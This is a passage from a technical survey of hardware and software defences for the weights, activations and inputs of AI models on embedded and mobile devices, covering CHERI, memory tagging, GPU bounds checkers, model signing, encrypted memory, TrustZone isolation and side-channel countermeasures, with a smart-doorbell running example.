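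Arm's tags have only 16 possible values, so a stray pointer has roughly a one in 16 chance of matching by accident. If the allocator gives neighbouring blocks different tags, the tag check is much more likely to catch an overflow from one block into the next. However, the allocator normally treats a tensor arena as one block and gives it one tag. The 100×100 image would still overwrite layer 1's output unless the runtime itself tagged each tensor separately.

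Memory tagging can protect weights, activations or inputs if they are in separate blocks that the main processor accesses. It does not check what an NPU writes by DMA. There is little public evidence about how well it works, or how much overhead it adds, for AI models on phones.

### Pointers that carry their bounds

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which contain an address, the limits of the memory the program may use, and its permissions. The processor checks these limits at every access, so CHERI does not depend on chance as tagging does. A program can narrow a capability but never widen it. If an overflow overwrites a capability with other data, a hidden bit marks it as invalid and the processor blocks its use.

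If an overflow in the doorbell corrupted the pointers in the arena's tail, CHERI would cause an error when the program used them, instead of letting later writes go somewhere else. To stop the overflow earlier, the runtime, TFLM, would have to set limits for each tensor. A compiler would normally set them around the whole arena, because the program declares it as one block. If TFLM limited the input image's pointer to bytes 0–27,647, the write of the 100×100 image would stop at the end of the input buffer.

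CHERI does not fully solve the problem of reused memory. *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) points out that a program with a valid capability can read memory it has not yet written to. A voice model given bytes 46,080–64,511 could therefore read the detector's old layer 2 output while staying within its bounds. An old pointer to the input image could also remain valid after layer 3 had reused the space. Some CHERI systems disable old capabilities after a program frees memory, but TFLM reuses tensor space without freeing it.

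Capabilities take twice as much memory as ordinary pointers. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) tested Arm's Morello, a research board with CHERI, and found that programs with many pointers could fit only half as much in the cache. The effect on models is probably smaller, since running them mostly involves reading long runs of weights. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, CHERI slowed a neural-network training program on a prototype processor by 15.1%, but a matrix multiplication ran 6.6% faster.

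### Checking an accelerator's memory accesses

An NPU can undo much of this protection if it writes to memory without following CHERI's rules. An IOMMU limits the damage, but it controls access in pages of 4,096 bytes. If the doorbell's input image started at the beginning of a page, it would fill six pages and three-quarters of a seventh, so an accelerator meant to read only the image could also read the next 1,024 bytes. IOMMUs are also often too large and slow for microcontrollers.

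Cheng and colleagues designed CapChecker, a circuit between the accelerator and memory, to enforce CHERI's limits without changing the accelerator. The driver gives CapChecker a capability for each buffer, and the circuit checks every access against its table of capabilities. *All-Caps!* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2026) describes CapChecker as a harness for hardware that the rest of the system does not trust.

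The prototype could store 256 capabilities. It slowed the system by an average of 1.4% in simulations of 19 programs, including matrix multiplication and part of neural-network training. The researchers also used an FPGA design to measure the prototype's size and power use. With some test data, most of the original accelerator programs had buffer overflows, for example when a user chose a loop count larger than the array size.

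CapChecker can stop an overflow at the buffer's edge if the accelerator's connections identify the buffer for each access. Otherwise, the driver puts a buffer number in the top eight bits of the address. A faulty calculation could change this number and let the accelerator reach another buffer belonging to the same task. An overflow in one layer might then change the model's weights, although it still could not reach another task's data.

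CapChecker can protect all three kinds of data while the accelerator uses them, but only if the driver sets it up correctly. Cheng and colleagues assumed the driver had no flaws, but real NPU drivers have had several flaws. They also excluded GPUs, whose memory management is more complex.

### Detecting overflows on GPUs

Some GPU tools put marker values called canaries before and after every buffer, not just on the stack, and check them periodically. These tools slow programs only slightly, but Guo and colleagues note that the tools miss over-reads, which don't change memory, and writes that skip over the canaries. By the time a tool detects an overflow, the program may already have used the corrupted weights or activations.

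Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer examines each instruction as a program runs, which makes it slow and mainly useful to developers. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (Singh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it with small CUDA programs that each contained one deliberate error. The tool's memory checker, memcheck, detected 18 of the 144 errors relevant to it.

Memcheck generally detected overflows that crossed unallocated memory, but not those that went straight into another allocated buffer, so an input that overflowed into neighbouring weights could go unreported. A separate checker found all four reads of uninitialised memory, which can expose residual data. Singh and colleagues chose many variants to expose blind spots, so the 12.5% detection rate does not apply to bugs in general. They got the same results on a workstation GPU and two data-centre GPUs, but did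 not test an embedded GPU.

More thorough detectors store each buffer's limits. *GPUArmor* measured an average slowdown of nearly 36% for one of these, cuCatch. The paper's own design reduces this to 8% but requires changes to the GPU's hardware.

*CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that needs no new hardware. It puts a tag in each pointer and stores the buffer's limits next to the buffer, so the program can check each access. It also tracks when stack memory has expired and randomises addresses, which makes an old pointer less likely to pass as valid. Unlike canaries, these checks can detect over-reads.

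Lu and colleagues tested CuSafe's security on 33 programs and found that it detected more kinds of error than existing tools. In speed tests on 44 programs, including two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it increased execution time by an average of 13% and memory use by 0.3%. If a GPU could process at most 30 camera frames a second, making the computation 13% longer would reduce the rate to about 26.5.

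The project's website reports 100% accuracy, but 33 programs are a small sample. Singh and colleagues point out that this set does not systematically cover reads of uninitialised memory or overflows between different kinds of GPU memory. They did not run CuSafe on their own larger set.

No one appears to have tested CuSafe on an embedded GPU. The *CuSafe* website demonstrates it on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop card. Embedded Jetson boards also run CUDA programs, so CuSafe might work on them, but the slowdown could differ. CuSafe does not support the GPUs in most phones.

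### Building bounds checks into a GPU

*CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) describes adding CHERI to a simple open-source GPU on an FPGA. GPUs have very large sets of registers, and capabilities would have roughly doubled the storage they need. But threads running together usually have the same limits in their capabilities, so the hardware can store those limits once. This cut the extra register storage from 103% to 14%. The GPU's logic still grew by about 18%.

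CHERI slowed the GPU by an average of 1.6% across 14 test programs. When the programs were translated into Rust, software bounds checks alone slowed them by 34%. The Rust compiler could rarely prove that a check was unnecessary, because each thread calculates its own position in an array.

CHERI's checks also cover the GPU's scratchpad, which a circuit outside the GPU, such as CapChecker, cannot monitor. They would stop a program from reading past the end of a scratchpad buffer. They would not by themselves stop it from reading data that another program had left in the memory its buffer now occupies, which is how LeftoverLocals worked. The prototype had only one of the many processing units in a normal GPU, so its results are weak evidence about the overhead in a commercial chip.

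An earlier design, GPUShield, slowed programs by only 0.8% in simulation. However, Naylor and colleagues note that an attacker could forge the buffer number GPUShield stores in each pointer, and that it cannot protect memory allocated while a GPU function is running.

### Available measures and the data they protect

A manufacturer could use several of these measures now, while others need chips that do not yet exist outside research.

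| Measure | Availability | Data protected |
|---|---|---|
| Size and offset checks | In released runtimes | All three kinds, against malformed files |
| MicroFlow | Open-source software | All three, while Rust code handles them |
| MPU | In many microcontrollers on sale | Weights in RAM, if read-only; activations and inputs, against less privileged code |
| PMP with user mode | Optional in RISC-V chips; the TFLM design is untested | Weights, against theft through the input program |
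| Memory tagging | In some recent phones | Any kind, if in a separate memory block |
| CHERI processors | Mostly research hardware | All three, if the runtime sets limits for each tensor |
| CapChecker | Simulation and FPGA prototype | All three, in buffers the accelerator uses |
| CHERI-SIMT | FPGA prototype | All three, in GPU memory and the scratchpad |
| GPUShield | Simulation | All three, in GPU buffers set up before a function starts |
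| Compute Sanitizer | Nvidia developer tool | None directly; it finds flaws during testing |
| CuSafe | Open-source software, shown on a desktop GPU | All three, in GPU memory |

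## Tests of signing, encryption and isolation for weights, activations and inputs

Size checks and memory protection don't help when someone reads a flash chip directly or probes the wires to DRAM. Encryption hides a model in storage or external memory, a signature lets the device check for changes before loading the model, and isolation keeps other software from accessing the copy in use. This copy is the hardest to protect, because ordinary arithmetic needs decrypted weights. Recent prototypes isolate it while adding very little delay, even on a microcontroller, but most don't defend against attackers who measure the chip's power use or probe its memory.

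### Signed models and secure boot

To sign a model, a manufacturer computes a hash of the file, a short value that depends on every byte, and combines it with a private key to make a signature. The device computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a single weight, the check fails. The Minerva update system uses only a checksum for transmission errors, which doesn't protect against tampering because an attacker can recalculate it.

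Secure boot applies the same check to the software a device runs. Permanent code in the chip verifies the bootloader, which verifies the firmware before starting it. The doorbell's model is part of its firmware, so one signature covers both. A model on a memory card is a separate file, so the application has to verify it.

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be unsafe to parse. Suppose a faulty conversion tool gives a tensor the dimensions 65,536 × 65,537, as in the Arm NN example, and the manufacturer signs the file without noticing. Every device accepts the signature, and a loader with Arm NN's mistake calculates the wrong size. The same could happen with a model bought from another company or altered by an attacker in the manufacturer's build system. Loaders therefore need size checks even for signed files. They should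 also verify the signature before parsing the model, so that files without a valid signature never reach the vulnerable code.

Old firmware usually keeps its valid signature, so a device may accept an older version with known flaws unless it has a version counter that can only increase. Secure boot also checks files only at start-up, so it does not detect later changes to weights in RAM.

Some systems check for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes attestation in which a model may run only if its watermark matches a device-specific signature. This is meant to keep unauthorised models off a vendor's hardware. Existing methods suit networks with millions of parameters but are hard to scale to language models with billions.

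### Readout locks and encrypted flash

Signing a model does not keep it secret. To prevent it from being read, microcontrollers with internal flash usually rely on a readout lock, while models on separate flash chips need encryption. Some microcontrollers decrypt external flash as the processor reads it, using a key stored in the microcontroller's permanent fuses.

Researchers have defeated both kinds of protection on widely used chips:

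| Reported | Chip | Protection | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | STM32F0 | Readout lock | A flaw in the debug port |
| 2018 | STM32F205 | Readout lock at its strictest setting | A voltage fault |
| 2019 | ESP32, early versions | Flash encryption and secure boot | A voltage fault that exposed the keys |
| 2020 | STM32F1 | Readout lock | A flaw in how the chip handles exceptions |
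| 2020 | nRF52840 | Debug port lock | A voltage fault |

A voltage fault is a brief disturbance to the power supply that makes a chip skip or misread a security check. Obermaier and Tatschner reported the STM32F0 flaw, and Schink and Obermaier reported the STM32F1 flaw. A researcher known as LimitedResults reported the attacks on the ESP32 and nRF52840. Espressif revised the ESP32, but in 2023 researchers at the security company Ledger recovered the encryption key from the revised version by measuring its power use.

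In the STM32F205 attack on a cryptocurrency wallet, the researchers lowered the lock to an intermediate setting that still protected flash but let a debugger read RAM, which held the wallet's secret. In an embedded AI system, that RAM could hold an input image and the activations computed from it.

All of these attacks require physical access to the device, which limits the threat to pictures more than the threat to the shared weights. The list does not include the doorbell's STM32F746, and a flaw in one chip family does not show that another has it.

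Bang and Lee tie a model to one device by encrypting a few important layers with a key kept in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. Without that TPM, a copy of the stored file is useless. On an Arm edge board, this added a modest delay when loading the model and none during inference. But the device decrypts the layers at loading and then runs the model in ordinary memory, so a cold boot attack or a program with enough privileges could still copy them.

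### Weights in use on a microcontroller

Cryptographic methods can run inference without decrypting the data, but they are far too slow for most embedded systems. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) lists two that take roughly 100 and 1,000 times as long as unprotected inference. Practical designs therefore decrypt the weights and control access to them.

On newer microcontrollers, TrustZone can isolate data from other software by placing it in the secure world, but it does not encrypt the data. Running the whole model there is difficult because secure memory is small. It is also risky because the inference code is large, and a flaw in that code could endanger the keys and update software in the same world.

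In June 2026, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, presented a design that avoids both problems by running the model in ordinary memory under temporary protection:

1. A small program in the secure world checks the hash of the inference code and of the unencrypted part of the model.
2. It decrypts the private part into ordinary RAM and marks that memory as secure, so other software cannot read it.
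3. For each inference, it turns off interrupts, makes the memory accessible again and starts the inference code. The chip has one core, so no other program can run until that code finishes.
4. It erases the stack, marks the memory as secure and turns interrupts back on.

The team tested this on a commercial development board with a small image classifier.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Chip | STM32L552, with a Cortex-M33 at 110 MHz |
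| Memory | 512 KB flash, 192 KB ordinary SRAM, 64 KB secure SRAM |
| Model | 76.4 KB, with the last three layers encrypted (38.6 KB) |
| Time per inference | 1,161.76 ms, compared with 1,160.93 ms for the baseline |
| Setting up the protected memory | 77 ms, normally once per session |
| Code added to the secure world | 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 for running everything there |

The complete model would not have fitted in the secure SRAM. The new design needs 38.6 KB of ordinary RAM for the decrypted layers, and the other layers run directly from flash.

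The added delay is only 0.83 ms, or 0.07%, but the baseline design also checks a signature on each request. Changing the usage policy, which mainly involves checking one signature, takes 457 ms on this chip, so signature checking may account for more than a third of the 1,162 ms. Signing a proof of the result takes another 230 ms. A product that currently neither checks signatures nor signs proofs would slow down by far more than 0.07%.

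Kiri and colleagues also tried to read the protected RAM, overwrite protected code, replay an old request, exceed the permitted number of inferences and substitute a different model identity. The chip or the secure program blocked every attempt. These results are better evidence than a speed test alone, although they ran only one test of each kind.

Limiting the number of inferences could also hinder attacks that recover weights through repeated runs. The attack on the Intel enclave needed about 24,000 runs to recover one layer with reasonable precision. A doorbell that wakes 20 times a day would take more than three years to reach 24,000 runs, so a manufacturer could set a limit well below that without affecting ordinary use.

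Half the weights are unencrypted in flash, so an attacker who reads the chip gets them. Encrypting only the last layers assumes that the other layers are of limited use to a thief, and the timing tests do not examine this assumption. Larger systems face the same trade-off. *AegisGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that shielding selected components left an attacker's copy with about 39% accuracy, similar to shielding the whole model, and that its method ran two to three times as fast as earlier partial methods.

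The design also leaves side channels and faults out of scope. The M-Step attack used interrupts on the same STM32L552 chip. Turning interrupts off during inference should prevent it during that time, but secure code that handles keys at other times might still be exposed. DMA transfers set up beforehand could also measure delays on the bus. A device that ignores interrupts for more than a second may miss network traffic or a button press.

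### Weights in use on a phone or edge computer

TrustZone's secure world on phones typically has only 10–32 MB of memory and no access to the NPU, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). ASGARD instead puts the model in a separate virtual machine (VM). A small hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, stops Android from reading the VM's memory and gives the VM direct control of the NPU. The hypervisor also controls the IOMMU, so other devices cannot reach the model by DMA.

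The model's owner sends the weights over an encrypted connection after checking that the virtual machine is genuine. Before shutting down, the virtual machine encrypts the model with its own key and saves it to ordinary storage.

Moon and colleagues tested the design on a Rockchip RK3588S, an Arm processor with a built-in NPU. MobileNetV1 inference took 2.01% longer with the protection than without it. Protected inference was 4.3 times as fast as their simulation of ShadowNet, an earlier system that disguises weights before sending work to an unprotected accelerator. These figures exclude the time spent passing messages between Android and the protected software.

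The overhead depends on how often the NPU interrupts the main processor. It sends an interrupt when it reaches an operation it doesn't support, and the processor then has to leave and re-enter the virtual machine. A small text-generation model initially ran 33.88% slower because this happened 38 times in one step. Grouping the unsupported operations reduced the interrupts to 20 and the slowdown to 3.26%.

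In the tests, the virtual machine had 512 MB of RAM, about 6% of the Galaxy S24's memory. It probably needed less, since the four models whose memory use the team plotted each stayed below 56 MB. The virtual machine's software image takes 17.4 MB. A phone could spare this much memory, unlike a microcontroller.

ASGARD protects against malicious software but does not encrypt the weights in DRAM, so cold boot and bus attacks remain possible. The NPU's interrupts are also visible to Android, and their timing may reveal something about the model's structure. The secure world and the hypervisor have to be trustworthy, because either could read the model.

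Language models make the memory problem worse. Keeping their weights in protected memory speeds up each reply but leaves less memory for other apps. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) address this with a TrustZone design that restores the weights in stages when needed. It also lets protected and ordinary software take turns using the NPU.

### Encrypting an accelerator's external memory

An accelerator can encrypt everything that leaves its chip, including activations. The difficulty is doing so without slowing down memory access. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, describe the usual method. The chip encrypts the address of a data block together with a version number, which produces a string of random-looking bits called a pad. It then combines the pad with the data using exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that flips a bit wherever the pad contains 1:

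stored data = original data XOR AES(address, version number)

The version number increases with every write. Without it, two successive values at one address would be encrypted with the same pad, and an observer could XOR the ciphertexts to find which bits had changed. Changing the pad should also defeat the dictionary method used in TEE.fail, because the same activation would produce a different ciphertext after each write.

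Encryption alone does not detect tampering. If Rowhammer flips a bit in the stored data, the same bit flips in the decrypted weight. The chip therefore needs an integrity tag, a short code calculated with a secret key from the data, address and version number. An ordinary processor also has to stop an attacker from restoring an old block along with its old tag and version number, which it does with a tree of further tags whose top stays on the chip.

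Tags can take up a lot of space. For a 4 MB model with 8-byte tags, the amount depends on how much data each tag covers:

| Data covered by one tag | Number of tags | Space for tags | Share of the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 65,536 | 512 KB | 12.5% |
| 512 bytes | 8,192 | 64 KB | 1.6% |
| 4 KB | 1,024 | 8 KB | 0.2% |

A general-purpose processor needs small blocks because a program may read any address at any time. An accelerator usually moves data in large tiles and in a predictable order, so one tag can cover a whole tile. However, the accelerator must then read the entire tile to check any part of it. A layer that needs only 1 KB from a 4 KB tile would fetch four times as much data as it uses. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which choosing tile and tag boundaries together improved performance by up to 33%.

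The predictable order also removes most of the version numbers. In the doorbell's detector, layer 3 writes its 36,864-byte output once for each picture. An accelerator could use one version number based on the picture and layer, instead of storing 576 numbers for separate 64-byte blocks. Weights do not change during inference, so they can keep the same version number. The chip can compute these numbers itself, so an attacker cannot alter them in DRAM and the tree of tags is unnecessary.

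MgX reports a slowdown of less than 1%, compared with 20–30% for general-purpose protection. GuardNN, from the same team, applies the idea to an accelerator that does not trust the main processor. None of its instructions can output private data unencrypted, even if malicious software controls the order in which they run.

The evidence for GuardNN's encryption is stronger than the evidence for its integrity checks. On an FPGA prototype, encryption slowed four image networks by at most 3.1%. The integrity checks were tested only in a simulation of a Google server accelerator, where they and encryption together increased memory traffic by 2.4%, compared with 35.3% for a conventional design. The text gives the average slowdown as 1.05%, but a table lists one network as taking 1.05 times as long, which is a 5% slowdown, so the average may also be about 5%.

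The chip area taken up by encryption circuits would matter more in a small device. Hua and colleagues estimate that these circuits would add only 0.3% to the area of the server chip. One version of their FPGA prototype needed three encryption circuits, each of which increased the use of basic logic by 8.2%.

TNPU, a similar design from 2022, also avoids the tree of tags. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) lists it as fully encrypting the data but not protecting against attacks on memory access patterns. GuardNN doesn't hide the model's structure, which it treats as public. Neither memory encryption nor integrity tags address power and electromagnetic leaks from the accelerator itself.

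Alternatives with less overhead encrypt only the most important weights or shuffle the rows and columns of weight tables. These methods may make a stolen model less accurate, but they do not protect a user's pictures. Simple checksums can detect some changes to weights, but an attacker who can flip several bits may be able to alter a weight without being detected.

### Code that takes the same time for every value

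An attacker can still learn about isolated weights from how the inference code behaves, as the Intel enclave experiment showed. Constant-time code counters this by running the same instructions and accessing the same memory addresses whatever the data.

ReLU is easy to write in constant time. An ordinary version checks whether a number is negative and takes a different path if it is. For a 32-bit integer x, a constant-time version can shift x right by 31 places, which gives all ones for a negative number and all zeros otherwise. It then inverts those bits and takes their bitwise AND with x. A value of 7 stays 7 and −7 becomes 0, and both cases run the same instructions.

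Exponentials are harder to compute in constant time because standard versions return early for very large or small inputs. A constant-time version limits the input to a safe range without branching and always performs the full calculation. Models with 8-bit activations could use a table of 256 precomputed results, but the address of the entry being read reveals the input. Reading all 256 entries every time would hide it but would be considerably slower.

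Spielman and colleagues warn that the compiler can undo this work by turning code without branches into code with them, so developers need to inspect the final machine code. They also point out that Intel leaves avoiding such leaks to the developers of enclave software. Language models deserve particular attention because they often use softmax, tanh and other functions based on exponentials.

An NPU may need less constant-time code. Lee and colleagues note that accelerators can calculate functions such as ReLU with dedicated circuits that always take the same number of cycles. Constant-time code is better than adding random delays, which did not prevent Tyvodar and colleagues from telling activation functions apart. However, an attacker can still learn the length of each layer when the code is constant-time, and the chip's power use can vary with the numbers it processes.

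### Clearing activations between users

The simplest protection for activations is to erase them once the model has finished. In the doorbell, the firmware would overwrite the 64,512 bytes of the arena that hold activations. At four bytes per write, this takes 16,128 writes, probably well under a millisecond on a 216 MHz processor. The firmware must not erase the arena's tail or any activations the model needs for its next run.

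Compilers sometimes remove code that clears memory, because the program never reads the zeros afterwards. Developers therefore need a clearing function that the compiler must keep. They also have to erase every copy of the data, including any in temporary buffers on the stack or in an accelerator's scratchpad.

The June 2026 design erases its stack before ordinary software can run again. An unexpected reset is harder to handle because SRAM can keep its contents if the power stays on, so an attacker who triggers a reset during inference might be able to read decrypted weights and activations. To prevent this, Kiri and colleagues suggest either clearing all ordinary RAM at start-up or recording where the stack was so that the secure program can erase it.

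ASGARD resets the NPU, which takes a few hundredths of a millisecond, before assigning it to another user. The hypervisor also wipes the virtual machine's memory before returning it to Android. The team turned off the NPU's optional SRAM so that no data could remain in it. This is cautious but may be less practical for models that need the SRAM for speed.

LeftoverLocals showed that a separate job to clear memory can run too late to prevent a leak. sNPU, a 2024 design for processors with built-in NPUs, instead uses hardware to block ordinary tasks from accessing secure tasks' scratchpad data. Its designers tested it on an FPGA, so a commercial chip might perform differently. This isolation stops direct reads while both tasks are active, but it does not hide how much power a computation uses or how long it takes.

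### Hiding memory traffic

Encryption does not hide how much data each layer reads and writes, but a device can disguise the pattern by adding dummy requests. In the doorbell's first four layers, each layer's activation traffic ranges from 36,864 to 55,296 bytes. Padding all four to the maximum would increase their combined traffic from 184,320 to 221,184 bytes, or 20%. Padding the much smaller layers later in the network to the same size would increase their traffic by a larger percentage.

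Other lightweight methods shuffle accesses around the boundaries between layers or split one layer into several. Lee and colleagues report that these methods have misled attackers into building less accurate copies of the model, but they usually have no mathematical guarantee. Oblivious RAM provides that guarantee by making the observed access pattern independent of the real one, but it greatly slows execution and increases memory traffic.

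Networks with many zeros need different protection. Compression makes the amount of traffic depend on how many values are not zero. Adding dummy zeros does not hide this if the compressor removes them. The HuffDuff attack feeds the network a series of pictures, each with one bright pixel. Moving the pixel towards the edge changes the number of non-zero results, which reveals the size of the network's filters.

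SparseLock compresses and encrypts tiles of data, then packs several into a bin of fixed size. The accelerator always fetches whole bins, so an observer cannot easily tell how much space each tile occupies. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that it ran about 47% faster than DNNCloak, the nearest competing secure design. This comparison gives little indication of the overhead of adding SparseLock to an unprotected accelerator. The design is meant to protect against attackers who watch memory and the bus, and it assumes that the processor, caches and accelerator are trustworthy and in one package.

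### Changing the order of calculations

A device can also disguise its calculations. In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker typically records the signal from thousands of runs, guesses a weight, and checks whether the guess predicts small differences in the signal. The attack works best if the device uses that weight at the same moment in each run.

In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) modified a small RISC-V processor to randomize when each calculation happens. The order in which a layer adds up integer products does not affect the result, so the processor starts each loop at a random position and shuffles the calculations in blocks of four or eight. In a loop of 16 that starts at position 3, for example, it could process positions 3–6 in a random order, then positions 7–10, and so on.

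The processor was tested on an FPGA with a loop of 16 weights. Without protection, an attacker needed between 22 and about 1,100 recordings to recover each weight. With blocks of four, an attacker who already knew the earlier weights could recover 10 of the 16 within a million recordings. With blocks of eight, that fell to four weights. A more realistic attacker, who had to recover the weights in order, recovered only the first with either block size.

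That first weight unexpectedly took about 50,000 recordings with blocks of four but only 5,238 with blocks of eight, so larger blocks were not better in every respect. The larger blocks also used 6.4% more of the FPGA's basic logic than the original processor, while the smaller blocks used 4.1% more. Apart from a little preparation, loops contain the same number of instructions as before, so the slowdown should be small.

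The experiment tested multiplication and addition in a loop, not a whole network. Protection improved with longer loops, and Narkthong and Xu expect most loops in real models to have at least a few hundred steps. The doorbell's loops may be shorter, because some layers in a MobileNet apply a 3×3 filter to each channel separately, so each result needs only nine multiplications. Shuffling the surrounding loops might help, but the published test does not show how much.

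Masking gives stronger protection by splitting each value into random parts. For example, a device could represent 100 as 230 and 126, which add up to 356, or 100 after subtracting 256. Each part looks random on its own, so power measurements of one part do not reveal the value. However, Lee and colleagues describe one approach that increased an accelerator's energy use 37.9 times. Its designers reduced the increase to 5.5 times by restricting every weight to a power of two, but that would still be too much for many battery-powered products.

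### From the sensor to the model

ASGARD is designed to keep a model's weights secret from the phone's software, but this does not automatically protect the pictures the model receives. ASGARD sends these inputs to the virtual machine through memory shared with Android, so a compromised operating system could copy or replace them.

The June 2026 microcontroller design also protects the path from the sensor to the model. The same isolated code reads the sensor and runs the model, and ordinary software cannot interrupt it between these two steps. The device then signs a proof that the expected code and model produced the result. Someone can check this proof without seeing the image, so a household could share an alert without sharing the image behind it.

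In the main speed test, the code read a stored image from flash. A separate test used images sent from a camera over a serial connection and averaged 1,428.42 ms per inference, 0.85 ms more than the baseline. That test included only ten inferences, enough to show that the camera input path works but not how it performs over months of use.

The proof cannot show that the picture is of a real event. Someone could hold a photograph in front of the lens or inject false signals where the camera connects to the device, and the device would still produce a valid proof. Detecting this would require a check on the scene or a camera that authenticates its own data.

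A protected path also has to limit DMA. Otherwise, malicious software could use a DMA controller to copy the picture even if the processor cannot read it. The STM32L552 has a security controller that applies memory permissions to DMA transfers. ASGARD requires every device with DMA to be behind an IOMMU that the hypervisor controls. The doorbell's STM32F746 has neither safeguard, so its camera driver and other firmware have to be trustworthy.

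Keeping pictures for less time reduces the damage if one of these protections fails. The doorbell could stop the camera's DMA after one frame, copy the picture into the model's input buffer and immediately erase the original. It could then clear the arena after inference and avoid saving the picture to a memory card. If it wakes 20 times a day and holds each picture for one second, pictures are in memory for 20 seconds a day instead of almost all the time. An attacker already running code on the device can still wait for the next visitor, but someone who steals the doorbell would probably find no picture to recover.
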